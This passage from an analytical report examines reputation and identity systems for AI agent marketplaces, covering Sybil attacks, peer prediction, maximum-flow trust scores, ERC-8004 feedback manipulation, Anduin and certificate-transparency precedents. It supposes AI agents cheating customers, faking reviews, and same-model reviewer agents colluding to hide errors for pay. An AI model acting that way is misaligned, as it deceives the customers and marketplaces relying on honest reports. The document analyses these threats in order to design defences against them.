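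A cheat could still get extra pseudonyms by persuading or paying other people to apply for them. The intermediary could guess who owns a pseudonym by watching which new one appears just after an application, unless applicants wait before using theirs. It also has a monopoly, because competing issuers would have to share their lists of applicants to stop anyone from getting a pseudonym from each. For AI agents, the limit would have to apply to their operators, and a company could register subsidiaries to get more pseudonyms.

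Mistakes also do more harm to an owner who can't replace their name. Friedman and Resnick's punishment lasts only one round, after which a player who has complied is trusted again. If a register kept every bad mark forever, an honest operator whose agent had malfunctioned once might never recover.

### Who is shut out

Any cost that deters a cheat from returning also falls on genuine newcomers. Suppose each job in the example costs the agent 4 in computing and other expenses. An established agent then makes a profit of 6 per job, while a newcomer loses 2 on each of its first 20 jobs and needs seven more at full pay to recover that 40. An operator that expects to do fewer than 27 jobs, or can't afford to lose 40 first, would stay out, however honest or skilled it was.

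Established agents benefit from this because they face fewer competitors and, under Friedman and Resnick's scheme, collect the dues. If they helped set a marketplace's rules, they would have reason to support higher dues than are needed to keep agents honest. Large companies would have a further advantage if new agents could start with their operator's record. A company with a good name could launch an agent at full pay, while a better agent from an unknown developer would earn 2 a job.

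Some designs try to let newcomers in without charging them money. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) describes Sporas, an older system in which newcomers start with the lowest possible score. Nobody can improve a bad score by changing names, but an honest newcomer has the same score as the worst cheat. Prost's own design, not yet implemented, puts newcomers on probation and has existing members vouch for them by putting something at stake. This would help people who lack money but know a member, and it would do little for complete outsiders.

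A marketplace could also subsidise newcomers, for example by topping up their pay on the first 20 jobs. But if an operator could claim the subsidy again under each new name, the marketplace would be paying for the restarts it wanted to prevent. It could avoid this by offering the subsidy only to operators who prove they are new with a name issued once per person, and asking everyone else for a stake. Only operators who could provide neither would have to work their way up from 2 a job.

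## False reports and fake reviewers

Making it hard for sellers to start over under a new name protects customers only if the ratings attached to a name are true. Real customers sometimes misreport real deals because they fear revenge or hope for a favour in return. A seller can also invent customers to praise it. A marketplace can give real customers reasons to be honest, but those reasons don't affect fake customers, because their owner decides what they report.

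### Revenge and flattery on eBay

Until 2007, eBay invited buyer and seller to rate each other as positive, neutral or negative after every sale, and published each rating immediately. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) analysed about 700,000 of these sales. Sellers left a rating 87 percent of the time if the buyer had already left one, and 51 percent otherwise. The correlation between the two ratings, where 1 would mean perfect agreement, was 0.88 when the buyer rated first and 0.35 when the seller did.

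Many sellers evidently waited to see what the buyer wrote. When both ratings were bad, the seller's came second more than 85 percent of the time. Some sellers probably retaliated out of anger, but later buyers could also take the retaliation as a warning, and it gave the first buyer a reason to agree to withdraw both ratings, which eBay allowed.

The buyer and seller both left bad ratings in only about 1 percent of the sales that both rated. The threat of retaliation mattered more than actual retaliation, because unhappy buyers kept quiet or waited for the seller to rate first. Dellarocas and Wood estimated that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with 21 percent of eBay sales, yet two thirds of rated users had a perfect record.

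Reciprocal rating also helped get many satisfactory sales onto the record, because sellers offered praise in return for praise. Bolton and colleagues therefore looked for a change that would stop revenge without stopping ratings altogether. One option was to hide both ratings until both parties had submitted them or a deadline had passed. Another was to keep the old system but let buyers add detailed ratings that sellers couldn't answer.

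Other marketplaces offered some evidence. On eBay's Brazilian site, which hid ratings in this way, buyers left problematic ratings in 19 percent of cases, compared with 1.4 percent in the United States. Differences between the countries could explain part of the gap. When RentACoder, a site for hiring programmers, switched to hidden ratings in 2005, the correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21, but the average rating hardly changed.

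To compare the two options directly, the researchers ran a laboratory market with 192 students. In each of 60 rounds, three buyers bid for a seller's product. The winner paid, and the seller then chose a quality between 0 and 100 percent. Buyers had no way to cheat, so a bad rating from a seller could only be retaliation.

| | Old system | Hidden ratings | Detailed ratings by buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
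| **Buyers who left a rating** | 80% | 68% | 77% |
| **Sellers who left a rating** | 60% | 34% | 57% |
| **Gain in efficiency over the old system** | – | 16% | 27% |
| **Chance of high quality from a seller with a score of 10** | 50% | 80% | 80% |

Efficiency here is the share of possible gains from trade that the students achieved, which was 47 percent under the old system. The 16 percent gain could be due to chance. The experiment also left out another weakness of hidden ratings. A dishonest seller can keep a bad rating hidden until the deadline by not submitting its own, and cheat more buyers in the meantime. An AI agent might complete thousands of sales before then.

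eBay chose detailed ratings. Sellers saw only averages, and only after at least ten ratings, so they couldn't tell who had marked them down. Among buyers who gave the lowest detailed ratings, about 15 percent still left a positive public one. Sellers retaliated against 0.4 percent of these buyers, but against 47 percent of those whose public rating was negative too.

A register for AI agents that publishes each rating with the reviewer's address, as ERC-8004 does, lacks this protection. Hiding the address would restore the protection but make fake reviewers harder to detect. The register's operator could check privately that each reviewer was a real customer and publish only averages, but everyone would then have to trust the operator.

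### Paying reviewers to be honest

Reviewers who are protected from revenge still need a reason to test a product carefully and report on it. Payment might give them one, but a marketplace can often check a review only against other reviews. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposed a method called peer prediction, which pays a reviewer according to how well its report predicts another reviewer's.

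Simply paying reviewers to agree would not work. Suppose half of all coding agents are good and satisfy 85 percent of their customers, and the other half are poor and satisfy 45 percent. After a bad experience, a reviewer should put the chance that the agent is good at only 21 percent, but the chance that the next customer will be satisfied at 54 percent. A reviewer paid for agreement would therefore report a good experience despite having had a bad one.

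Under peer prediction, the marketplace does this calculation itself. If the first reviewer reports a good experience, the marketplace expects the second to do the same with a probability of 71 percent. If the first reports a bad one, the figure is 54 percent. It then pays the first reviewer according to the probability p that it had given to what the second actually reported. One suitable formula is $1.25 + ln(p), where the $1.25 only keeps the payments positive:

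| First reviewer's report | Second reports good | Second reports bad |
|---|---|---|
| **Good** | $0.91 | $0.01 |
| **Bad** | $0.63 | $0.48 |

If the second reviewer is honest, a reviewer who had a bad experience can expect $0.56 for reporting it honestly and $0.49 for lying. After a good experience, the figures are $0.65 and $0.58. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, and reviewers can benefit from it without doing any calculations. Reporting a bad experience pays moderately well whatever the second reviewer reports, while reporting a good one pays well only if the second reviewer also reports a good experience.

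Honest reporting isn't the only equilibrium. Deliberati's *Information Elicitation Mechanisms* points out that reviewers can also coordinate on always giving the same report. If both reviewers always report a good experience, each gets $0.91, and one that switched to a bad report would get $0.63. Honest reviewers average only $0.62, so both earn more by lying, and they don't have to test the product. Always reporting a bad experience is also an equilibrium, since each gets $0.48 and would get $0.01 by switching, but it is less attractive.

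Suppose some reviewers praise everything and the marketplace picks the second reviewer at random. With these numbers, a reviewer who has a bad experience does better by reporting it only if more than about 80 percent of the others are honest. Deliberati suggests that one participant known to be scrupulously honest may be enough to establish the expectation of truth. That would work if the marketplace compared everyone's report with that participant's, but the participant would then have to test every product.

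Miller and colleagues suggest choosing the second reviewer only after all reports are in, and having an outside expert investigate suspicious patterns. They also show how to have reviewers fund each other's payments so that, as a group, they can't gain money by lying, although lying would still save them work.

Sellers could also bribe reviewers. In the example, a reviewer with a bad experience loses only 7 cents by lying, so a 10-cent bribe would be enough to buy a good review. To withstand a bribe of $7, the marketplace would have to multiply every payment by more than 100 and pay up to about $91 for a review.

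The method also assumes that different customers' experiences reflect the same underlying quality. Miller and colleagues warn that a seller who deliberately varies its quality might violate this assumption. Reviewers must have no better way to predict each other's reports than their own experience. That may not hold for AI agents running on the same model. They might all like a polished answer that contains a hidden error, and a reviewer that noticed the error could earn more by not reporting it.

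### One attacker, many names

Peer prediction fails completely if one party controls both reviewers. This can happen in a Sybil attack, where one party runs many identities that pose as independent. The colluding agents in the earlier gossip experiment usually earned less than the honest ones, but only two agents colluded.

The computer scientist John Douceur analysed the problem in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). Participants in a network know each other only through messages, and one computer can send messages under any number of names. According to Prost's summary, a network can't prevent such attacks without a central authority that vouches for identities, except under unrealistic assumptions about resources and coordination.

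A network could ask each identity to solve a puzzle that keeps a whole computer busy. This test would work only if everyone had roughly equal computing power and every identity had to answer at the same time. Otherwise, an attacker with 100 computers could pass as 100 participants, and an attacker with one computer could solve the puzzles one after another.

### How trust spreads through a network

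If a network can't keep fake identities out, it can try to give their opinions little weight. EigenTrust, a system designed for file-sharing networks, gives more weight to recommendations from participants whom others trust. Each participant divides one unit of trust among the partners it has had good experiences with. The system then repeatedly passes trust along these links until each participant's share stops changing.

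If two fake participants recommend only each other, any trust that reaches them never leaves. EigenTrust deals with this by choosing some participants as trusted in advance and returning part of all trust to those participants in every round.

Suppose P is trusted in advance and gives all its trust to H, an honest participant. H gives 90 percent of its trust to P and, by mistake, 10 percent to a fake. The fake and its partner pass all their trust to each other. If trust moved only in these ways, the two fakes would eventually hold all of it. If the system also sends 20 percent of all trust back to P in each round, they end up with 15 percent, because about 3 percent flows to them per round and stays for five rounds on average.

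*Internet 3.0* (Krishanamachari and Rajesh, 2025) proposes a related ranking for AI agents, based on how often other agents call them and how well they perform. Callers report these figures, so a group of agents could rise by calling each other for no real purpose. The proposal lets the called agent confirm the number of calls, but colluding agents would confirm each other's reports. Random audits of 1 to 5 percent of reports offer more protection. If auditors check 2 percent and a group files 100 false reports, the auditors have an 87 percent chance of examining at least one, though they still have to recognise it as false.

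Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman showed in *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* (2005) that attackers can always game symmetric reputation scores, a large class of scores that depend only on the pattern of links between participants and not on who the participants are. An attacker can copy the entire network by creating a fake version of every participant and linking the fakes in the same way. Since the copy has the same pattern as the original, the fake version of the most trusted participant must get the same score as the real one.

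EigenTrust avoids this attack because fake participants can't copy the special position of its pre-trusted participants. According to Prost, however, it is still not fully proof against fake identities. Cheng and Friedman found that some scores that measure trust from a particular participant's position are fully proof against them. With these scores, the same seller can have a different score depending on who is asking.

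### Why maximum flow limits fakes

One such score treats trust as something that flows through pipes of limited width. Take a network with five members. A wants to know whether to trust M, a seller that belongs to an attacker. A already trusts B and C, B has had one real deal with M, and F is a fake that M's owner created:

| Link | Most trust it can carry |
|---|---|
| **A to B** | 5 |
| **A to C** | 4 |
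| **B to M** | 2 |
| **M to F** | 1,000 |
| **F to M** | 1,000 |

M's score from A's point of view is the maximum flow, the largest amount of trust that can travel from A to M at once. Here it is 2, because the only link from the honest members (A, B and C) to the attacker's side (M and F) has a width of 2. The two links of width 1,000 don't raise the score because they lie on the attacker's side. A thousand more fakes wouldn't raise it either, though each could add a point if the score were a count of M's recommendations.

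To raise the score, the attacker has to persuade an honest member to trust it. If F persuaded C to trust it up to 1, the flow would rise to 3. However many fakes the attacker creates, its score can't exceed the total trust that honest members have extended to its network.

However, the limit applies to each identity's score separately. F also has a score of 2, because trust can reach it through M. An attacker could create any number of other fakes that score 2 in the same way, and fill a list of sellers with them. To limit the attacker's total takings, each deal would have to use up some of the trust behind it, as in the payment system that Zhang and colleagues proposed to protect against theft.

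Honest newcomers are also worse off under this score. A seller that has never dealt with A's contacts, or with their contacts, scores 0 for A, however many satisfied customers it has elsewhere.

### ERC-8004, an open register for agents

ERC-8004, the proposed Ethereum standard, has no such built-in limit. It went live on Ethereum on January 29, 2026, and on two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, about four days later. The design has three registers. The first assigns each agent an identity and a link to a file that describes the agent and its services, and the second collects feedback. The third is for independent checks of an agent's work, such as having a validator repeat the task, but nobody had deployed this register on these blockchains by mid-May.

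To leave feedback, a reviewer submits a number and up to two labels of its choice, such as "uptime". The reviewer can also link to a file with more detail, including a proof of payment, but the register doesn't require or check this. Reviewers can withdraw feedback, which marks it as withdrawn without deleting it, and anyone can post a reply. The contract rejects feedback from an agent's registered owner or operator, but the owner can get around this by opening another wallet.

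The standard does not set a method for combining feedback, so to get an average, a program has to specify which reviewers to include. According to the standard, averages over all reviewers are open to Sybil attacks. Its designers expected other services to work out which reviewers deserve trust.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* examined every registration and every piece of feedback on the three blockchains up to May 13, 2026:

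| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Registered agents** | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| **Agents with a valid file that lists a service** | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| **Pieces of feedback** | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| **Median cost of pushing a score past 90** | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| **Reviewers flagged as likely Sybils** | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| **Rated agents left with no valid feedback** | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

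Only small shares of agents had a listed service, and the shares with a working service may be even smaller. On Ethereum, 53 percent of agents had no link to a file. Some of these registrations were legitimate reservations, and some platforms registered identities in bulk to hand out to users.

The feedback would be hard to use even if every reviewer were honest, because reviewers used the same number field for different things. Some rated agents from 0 to 5, others from 0 to 100, and others entered an agent's revenue in dollars. Labels didn't solve this, since reviewers on Ethereum used both rating scales under the label "review".

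A plain average of such numbers is also easy to manipulate. The most-rated agent had 1,552 pieces of feedback averaging 99.9, and a single entry of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero. Limiting entries to the range 0 to 100 would prevent this attack, but it wouldn't stop someone from adding many fake top ratings. An agent with ten ratings that average 80 needs ten more ratings of 100 to reach 90, which would cost about 3 cents on Base. The median agent needed only one rating of 100.

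Manipulating an agent's score costs little compared with what agents earn. On Base, the median agent with traceable payments had received $0.70, or 259 times the median cost of manipulating its score. Few reviewers could show that they were customers. On each blockchain, between 98.7 and 100 percent of feedback included neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, 94 percent of reviewers had never made the kind of transfer that most x402 payments use.

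To find likely Sybils, the researchers traced where each reviewer's wallet got its first money and grouped wallets with a common source. A common source does not prove a shared owner, and the paper describes the groups as candidates. But in the largest groups, reviewers moved from agent to agent and left the same scores and labels each time, which supports the suspicion.

Removing the flagged feedback would leave nearly seven in eight rated agents on Base with no reputation, as the last row of the table shows. Among agents that would keep some feedback, the flagged reviewers had raised scores by a median of 11 points on Ethereum but lowered them by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

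### Proposed repairs

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* makes six recommendations, which its researchers also discussed with the standard's proposers:

- **Check for life.** The standard should define one test for whether an identity belongs to an active agent, and search tools should hide those that fail it.
- **Define the labels.** Each label should have a unit and a permitted range, and one label should stand for an overall rating.
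- **Use a sturdier average.** A median or trimmed average would limit extreme entries, and a cap would limit repeated ones. One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times.
- **Tie feedback to a deal.** Reviewers should have to refer to a payment or a verified task, or the register should at least count their feedback separately if they don't.
- **Make influence expensive.** Reviewers could put up a stake, or their weight could depend on how much they had paid.
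- **Group related wallets.** Wallets with the same source of money should share one limited vote, and an owner's whole group should be unable to rate its own agent.

The changes to labels and averages would help against careless reviewers as well as dishonest ones. The other changes might only lead attackers to change their methods. Once wallets funded from a common source lose influence, an attacker has reason to fund each one separately. Proof of payment won't stop a seller that buys from itself. The seller can pay itself $100 through a fake customer and lose only the transaction fee, and the fake customer can then prove a large purchase.

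### Anduin: ratings from payments

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tries to solve self-payment with a version of maximum flow. Its dataset contains 66 million x402 payments made between March 23 and August 26, 2026, in which about 163,000 buyers paid about 50,000 sellers a total of $6.1 million. The median payment was one cent.

The system rates sellers using payments rather than reviews. To rate a new seller for a particular buyer, it starts with sellers that the buyer already pays, finds their other customers, and checks which other sellers those customers pay. Suppose a buyer has paid a translation agent $4. One other customer has paid the translation agent $8 and a new research agent $8, and another has paid each agent $1. The maximum flow from the buyer to the research agent is $4, because it can't exceed the amount the buyer has paid.

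This strict version often gives many sellers the same score. Another version multiplies the buyer's $4 by the number of customers who connect the two agents. There are two here, so the score is $8. In both versions, the score cannot exceed the $9 that those customers paid the translation agent.

If both customers were fakes belonging to the research agent's owner, the owner would get back the $9 they paid to the research agent but not the $9 they paid to the translation agent. Ramji and colleagues prove that an attacker's score can't exceed what it spends at sellers the buyer already uses, however many fakes it creates.

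They tested the ratings on 813 buyers who later paid a seller that was new to them. The buyers had about 381 candidates each on average. The table shows how often each method ranked the buyer's actual next choice first, and what an attacker would have to spend to get its own seller onto all 813 lists:

| Ranking by | Actual choice ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of a place in the top 25 |
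|---|---|---|---|
| **Number of a seller's buyers** | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| **Spending by customers of the same sellers** | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| **Number of customers of the same sellers** | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| **Anduin, strict flow** | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| **Anduin, multiplied flow** | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

Anduin's multiplied version is about as accurate as a simple count of shared customers but 23 times as expensive to manipulate. Manipulating it costs $8,259, which is 20 percent of what the 813 buyers had spent in 90 days, or about $10 per buyer. A cheat would need about 1,000 sales at the median price to recover that $10. The protection is weaker where more money is at stake. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, and an attacker could reach the top of that buyer's list for $291, or 2.3 percent of the buyer's spending.

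The real cost may be lower still, because the calculation counts money spent at honest sellers as lost, even if the attacker needed what it bought, such as translations. The proof also holds only if the attacker controls none of the sellers the buyer already uses, so it doesn't cover a seller that gains a buyer's trust with a cheap, honest service and then vouches for a dishonest seller.

A more basic limitation is that Anduin gives a cheated customer's payment as much weight as a satisfied customer's. About half of the buyer-seller pairs in the data had only one payment between them. The accuracy test has the same limitation, because it measures whether Anduin predicts where buyers go next, not whether they get good work there.

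All four of the paper's authors worked at Circle when they did the research, although one has since left. Circle issues USDC, the digital dollar used for most x402 payments, and sells payment tools for AI agents. Circle would benefit if agents needed a history of such payments to find customers. This doesn't affect the proof, but it is a reason to want an independent comparison with methods that use reviews or other kinds of payment.

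Ramji and colleagues also tried counting the number of different days on which a buyer had paid a seller. This favours sellers whose customers come back, and it raised the share of correct first choices to 25.5 percent. An attacker can also make fake customers return, but only one day at a time. The paper does not estimate how much that delay would hinder an attacker.

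## Web certificates and public logs as a precedent

Web browsers connect to millions of unfamiliar servers and rely on certificate authorities to vouch for the servers' identities. When a browser opens a secure site, the server presents a certificate, a file that links the site's domain name to a public key. The browser checks that an authority it trusts has signed the certificate and that the server holds the matching private key.

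Before signing a certificate, the authority is supposed to check that the applicant controls the domain. It usually signs with an intermediate key, which it has certified with its main key, called a root. Makers of browsers and operating systems keep lists of the roots they trust.

Browsers accept a certificate for any domain from any authority on their trusted list. A bank that chooses a careful authority is therefore still exposed to careless ones. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) notes that a single rogue authority is enough to put everyone at risk.

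This happened in 2011 at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reports that an intruder entered its network on June 17 and issued the first fake certificate on July 10. DigiNotar noticed on July 19, revoked the fakes it knew of, and believed it had contained the break-in. But it had missed a certificate for google.com, which came to light only when someone posted it publicly on August 28. By then, attackers had used it for weeks to pose as Google to about 300,000 users, nearly all in Iran.

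The investigators found 531 fake certificates but couldn't rule out more. DigiNotar kept its logs on servers that the intruder had taken over, and the intruder had deleted or altered records. Since nobody could reliably tell DigiNotar's genuine certificates from the fakes, browsers rejected all of them. De Tomas Colatin reports in *DigiNotar (2011)* that the company went bankrupt.

### How Certificate Transparency works

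According to Cloudflare, the break-in led to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of certificates. Several independent organisations run the logs. Anyone can read them, and nobody can remove or alter an entry unnoticed. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) describes the design in detail.

An authority can send a log a copy of a certificate before issuing it. The log accepts the copy only if it leads back to an authority that the log recognises, which prevents the log from being flooded with junk entries. The log then returns a signed timestamp, which amounts to a promise to include the certificate. The authority puts the timestamp in the finished certificate, where the browser looks for it. Many browsers reject certificates without timestamps from at least two logs, so authorities have a strong reason to log everything they issue.

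The log arranges its entries in a hash tree so that others can check that its operator keeps its promises. If the log contains eight certificates, it hashes each one, combines neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats the pairing until only one hash is left. The log signs and publishes this root hash, which would change if any of the eight certificates changed.

Someone who has certificate 3 and the root hash can check that the certificate is in the log without downloading the other seven. The log needs to supply only three hashes:

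| Step | Hash supplied by the log | Result of the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| **Hash certificate 3** | none | hash of 3 |
| **Combine with its neighbour** | hash of 4 | hash of 3–4 |
| **Combine with the next pair** | hash of 1–2 | hash of 1–4 |
| **Combine with the other half** | hash of 5–8 | hash of 1–8 |

If the final result matches the root hash, the certificate is in the log. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log with a billion entries needs about thirty hashes, because 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion. At the usual 32 bytes each, they take up less than a kilobyte.

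A second kind of proof shows that the log has only added entries. Suppose an auditor saved the root hash when the log had six certificates, and the log now has eight. The log supplies the hashes of certificates 1–4, 5–6 and 7–8. The auditor combines the first two to get the old root hash, and all three to get the new one. If the log had deleted or changed any of the first six certificates, no set of hashes would produce both root hashes.

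These proofs don't help if the log shows different people different trees, each internally consistent. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and say users have to trust each log to some extent. People could catch such a log by comparing the root hashes they received, but the specification doesn't define how to do this.

### Who reads the logs

The logs can't stop an authority from issuing a bad certificate, so monitors have to find and report it. They regularly download new entries and look for certificates that a domain's owner didn't ask for.

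Monitors can miss certificates in the public logs. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian authority called Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service that millions of devices use to look up domain names. Fina said they were for internal testing. It had put them in the public logs, but Cloudflare didn't act until September 2025.

Cloudflare runs logs itself and offers customers a monitor that warns them about such certificates. But its alerts didn't cover IP addresses, it hadn't filtered them well enough for staff to keep up, and it hadn't switched them on for all of its own domains. Its staff also misjudged the first two reports of the problem from outsiders. The company found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates.

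A public log of AI agents' conduct would also need readers, and it would probably contain far more harmless entries that look alarming than a certificate log does. Someone would have to pay for the reading, unless agents did it as part of checking their own partners.

### How browsers exclude an authority

The specification leaves it to others to decide what to do once a monitor finds a bad certificate. The companies that keep the lists of trusted roots can impose the strongest penalty, which is to stop trusting an authority. Visitors to its customers' sites then see a full-page warning, so the authority has little to sell.

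The case against Symantec, then the owner of several large certificate brands, began with a posting to a public Mozilla newsgroup on January 19, 2017. According to Böck (2017), in *Google plans to distrust all current Symantec certificates*, the posting concerned questionable certificates, including some for domains whose owners hadn't requested them. Google reported in *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) that the investigation found Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight, and had known about security weaknesses at these organisations for some time.

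Google first proposed to reduce the maximum age of Symantec certificates with each new version of Chrome. SANS, a security training organisation, listed the proposed limits, which began at 33 months, then fell to 27 and 21. After a long public debate, Google and others agreed on a different timetable in July. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes the first stages, in which Chrome 65 stopped accepting certificates issued after December 1, 2017, and Chrome 66 rejected those issued before June 2016. Google scheduled the end of trust in the remaining certificates for October 2018, 21 months after the newsgroup posting. Symantec decided to sell its certificate business to DigiCert, another authority.

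Entrust, one of the oldest certificate authorities, lost Chrome's trust after many smaller failures. Ristić's *Entrust in Trouble* (2024) described persistent technical problems going back to 2020, which Mozilla and others thought Entrust had handled badly. A few hours later, Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates. It cited six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve, all documented in public incident reports. Mozilla announced its own cut-off about a month later (PPC Land, *Chrome and Mozilla to distrust Entrust TLS certificates in late 2024*, 2024).

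Entrust didn't dispute the record. In *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement*, Wilkinson (2024) expressed the company's disappointment but wrote that it understood what had led to the decision. Dickson (2024), writing for Google in *Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store*, said Entrust might regain trust if it made genuine changes. This resembles the leading eight's principle that a bad player can become good again, although a certificate authority can't recover with a single good act.

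In May 2025, Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) announced the same penalty for Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary, again for a pattern of failures. Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* (2025) described the case as a repeat of earlier ones. The earlier exclusions evidently hadn't been enough to make every authority behave well.

### Eight keys anyone could guess

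The latest case shows how fast browsers can act. In October 2026, a researcher known as Wayne discovered that the secret keys for eight intermediate certificates of eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority, were easy to guess. Each key should have been a random number more than 100 digits long. According to Help Net Security's *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* (2026), all eight were below 256, and one was 4. Anyone could have used the keys to forge a certificate for any website.

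Wayne's report came at 18:05 UTC on Saturday, October 17, according to Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026). Google blocked the certificates in Chrome that evening, and Mozilla blocked them in Firefox a few hours later. Apple followed on Monday and Microsoft on Tuesday. On Thursday, eMudhra announced that it would leave the web-certificate business. Otto (2026) reports in *eMudhra kills its certificate business after researchers cracked its private keys* that the company's shares fell 40 percent in two days.

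Much of the investigation took place in Mozilla's public incident file, *eMudhra* (2026), where Wayne posted proof that he had the keys and eMudhra's staff responded to questions. eMudhra blamed a faulty script. Google had asked how eMudhra handled its other keys, and the answers didn't satisfy it. Google therefore ended trust in new certificates from eMudhra's other root after November 16 (Chrome Root Program, *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store*, 2026). Google had no proof that this root was unsafe, but it expected eMudhra to show convincingly that the danger was limited to the eight known keys.

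Publishing evidence doesn't help much with detection until someone thinks of the right test. Helme (2026) points out in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds* that the certificates had been public for 17 months, and that anyone who looked at one could have recovered its key in milliseconds. But they passed every structural check, so the only way to discover the fault was to try small numbers.

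Chrome's users probably came to no harm, because the logs contained no website certificates signed with these keys, and Chrome by default rejects certificates that aren't in the logs. Most other software lacks this protection. Helme lists common tools for downloading files and running programs, including curl, Python and Node, that by default don't check the logs or whether an authority has revoked a certificate. AI agents often reach services through tools like these, so they may be easier to deceive than a person with an up-to-date browser.

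### The cost of excluding a large authority

Google requires a certificate authority to bring Chrome's users more value than risk. An authority with many customers is therefore harder to exclude, however careless it is, because warnings would also appear on the sites of customers who had done nothing wrong. DigiNotar's customers included the Dutch government, and IEEE Spectrum reported the disruption to the government's online services in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*.

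Browser makers have responded by giving notice and, in recent cases, sparing certificates that were already in use:

| Authority | Reason | Notice before Chrome's cut-off | Existing certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Symantec** | Improper issuing and poor oversight | 13 months for the last stage | Phased out |
| **Entrust** | Repeated compliance failures | 4.5 months | Still accepted |
| **Chunghwa Telecom, Netlock** | Repeated compliance failures | 2 months | Still accepted |
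| **eMudhra's eight keys** | Anyone could forge certificates | None | Blocked |

The authority's size is only part of the explanation, because a guessable key, unlike a pattern of poor incident reports, is an emergency. Still, a smaller company than Symantec might not have got 13 months.

The logs make the gentler penalty possible. An authority could write a false date into a new certificate to make it look old, but it couldn't get an old timestamp from an honest log. Chrome therefore relies on the log's timestamp rather than the certificate's date. Customers can keep using their existing certificates until they expire and then move to another authority.

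A marketplace for AI agents could do much the same by barring an agent from new jobs while letting it finish those it had started. This would reduce the harm to customers, although it would be a poor response to an agent that was stealing from them. An agent that half the marketplace depended on could also still expect lenient treatment and behave accordingly.

### What would carry over to AI agents

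The most useful feature for a reputation system is that everyone judges from the same evidence, even if they reach different verdicts. For example, Microsoft trusted Fina by default, while Google, Apple and Mozilla did not. A company that disagrees with another's decision can look up the certificates and incident reports behind it, which players with private opinions in the earlier models can't do.

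Public logs would also protect agents' records from silent deletion. The intruder at DigiNotar could alter the evidence because it was stored on DigiNotar's own servers. If an agent's signed receipts and bad reviews went into logs run by others, neither the agent's operator nor a hacker could quietly remove them. Laurie and colleagues note that the technique works for any kind of data, provided the log has a rule for what to accept.

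Unlike image scoring, the web's new rules also didn't need a head start, because a few browser makers could switch most users to them with a software update. Large marketplaces or payment networks might have similar reach among AI agents.

Such enforcers have a lot of power. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Chrome’s March 2027 certificate change puts some website operators on a deadline* that Chrome will soon show warnings on sites that rely on certain certificate authority keys of one cryptographic type, so their operators will have to adapt to Google's schedule. This kind of power is easier to accept over companies that sell certificates than over people.

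### Where the analogy fails

The logs record that an authority issued a certificate for a name, but not what the owner of that name does. A fraudster who registers a domain can get a valid certificate for it. The system checks only the conduct of the authorities, and only whether they issue certificates correctly.

That task is unusually easy to observe. To deceive a browser that requires logging, an attacker has to use a certificate with timestamps from the logs, so the attack leaves public evidence. Faulty code from an AI agent can do damage without the agent publishing anything. A marketplace could withhold payment until both sides had logged a job, but the entry would have the same limits as a payment receipt.

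Domain owners can also easily recognise bad certificates for their domains, because they know which ones they ordered. Nobody has a comparable list for checking an agent's conduct. When a customer complains about a translation, the log doesn't show whether the customer is right, mistaken or lying.

There are also far more agents than certificate authorities. Browsers trust a limited set of authorities and examine each one before adding it, so an excluded authority can't come back the next day under a new name. If one in a thousand of the 550,000 agent identities on blockchain markets got into serious trouble each year, someone would have to investigate 550 cases, and experts spent weeks questioning eMudhra alone. Most cases would therefore need an automatic procedure, which would probably make more mistakes and be easier to game.

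A marketplace can replace most agents more easily than the web can replace a large certificate authority. It could therefore exclude agents sooner and on less evidence, provided honest operators can appeal.

### The Agent Name Service

The Agent Name Service (ANS) applies the web's approach to AI agents. Its *Verifiable identity for AI agents* describes ANS as an open specification that combines domain names, certificates and transparency records. An agent's name includes its software version and a domain, as in v1.0.0.payments.example.com. Another agent can check that the identity belongs to that domain, that the registration is current, and that the other party holds the right key. A registration authority handles applications, and a transparency log provides receipts that others can verify.

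ANS was still at an early stage in late 2026. Its published specifications were drafts, although it had become a project of the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source software, and developers could run a reference version on their own computers.

Sine (2026) argues for ANS in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*. Sine is an executive at GoDaddy, which contributed to ANS and sells domain names, so the company would benefit if every agent needed one. He writes that ANS lets businesses verify who operates an agent, whether its software matches the registered version, and whether its software or owner has changed.

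In his example, a company uses an AI agent to compare suppliers. One supplier buys the agent, keeps its software and domain name, and nudges it to recommend the supplier's own products. A check of the software would find nothing wrong, so the company would have to notice the change of owner. If the supplier secretly paid for recommendations instead, there would be no change of owner to notice.

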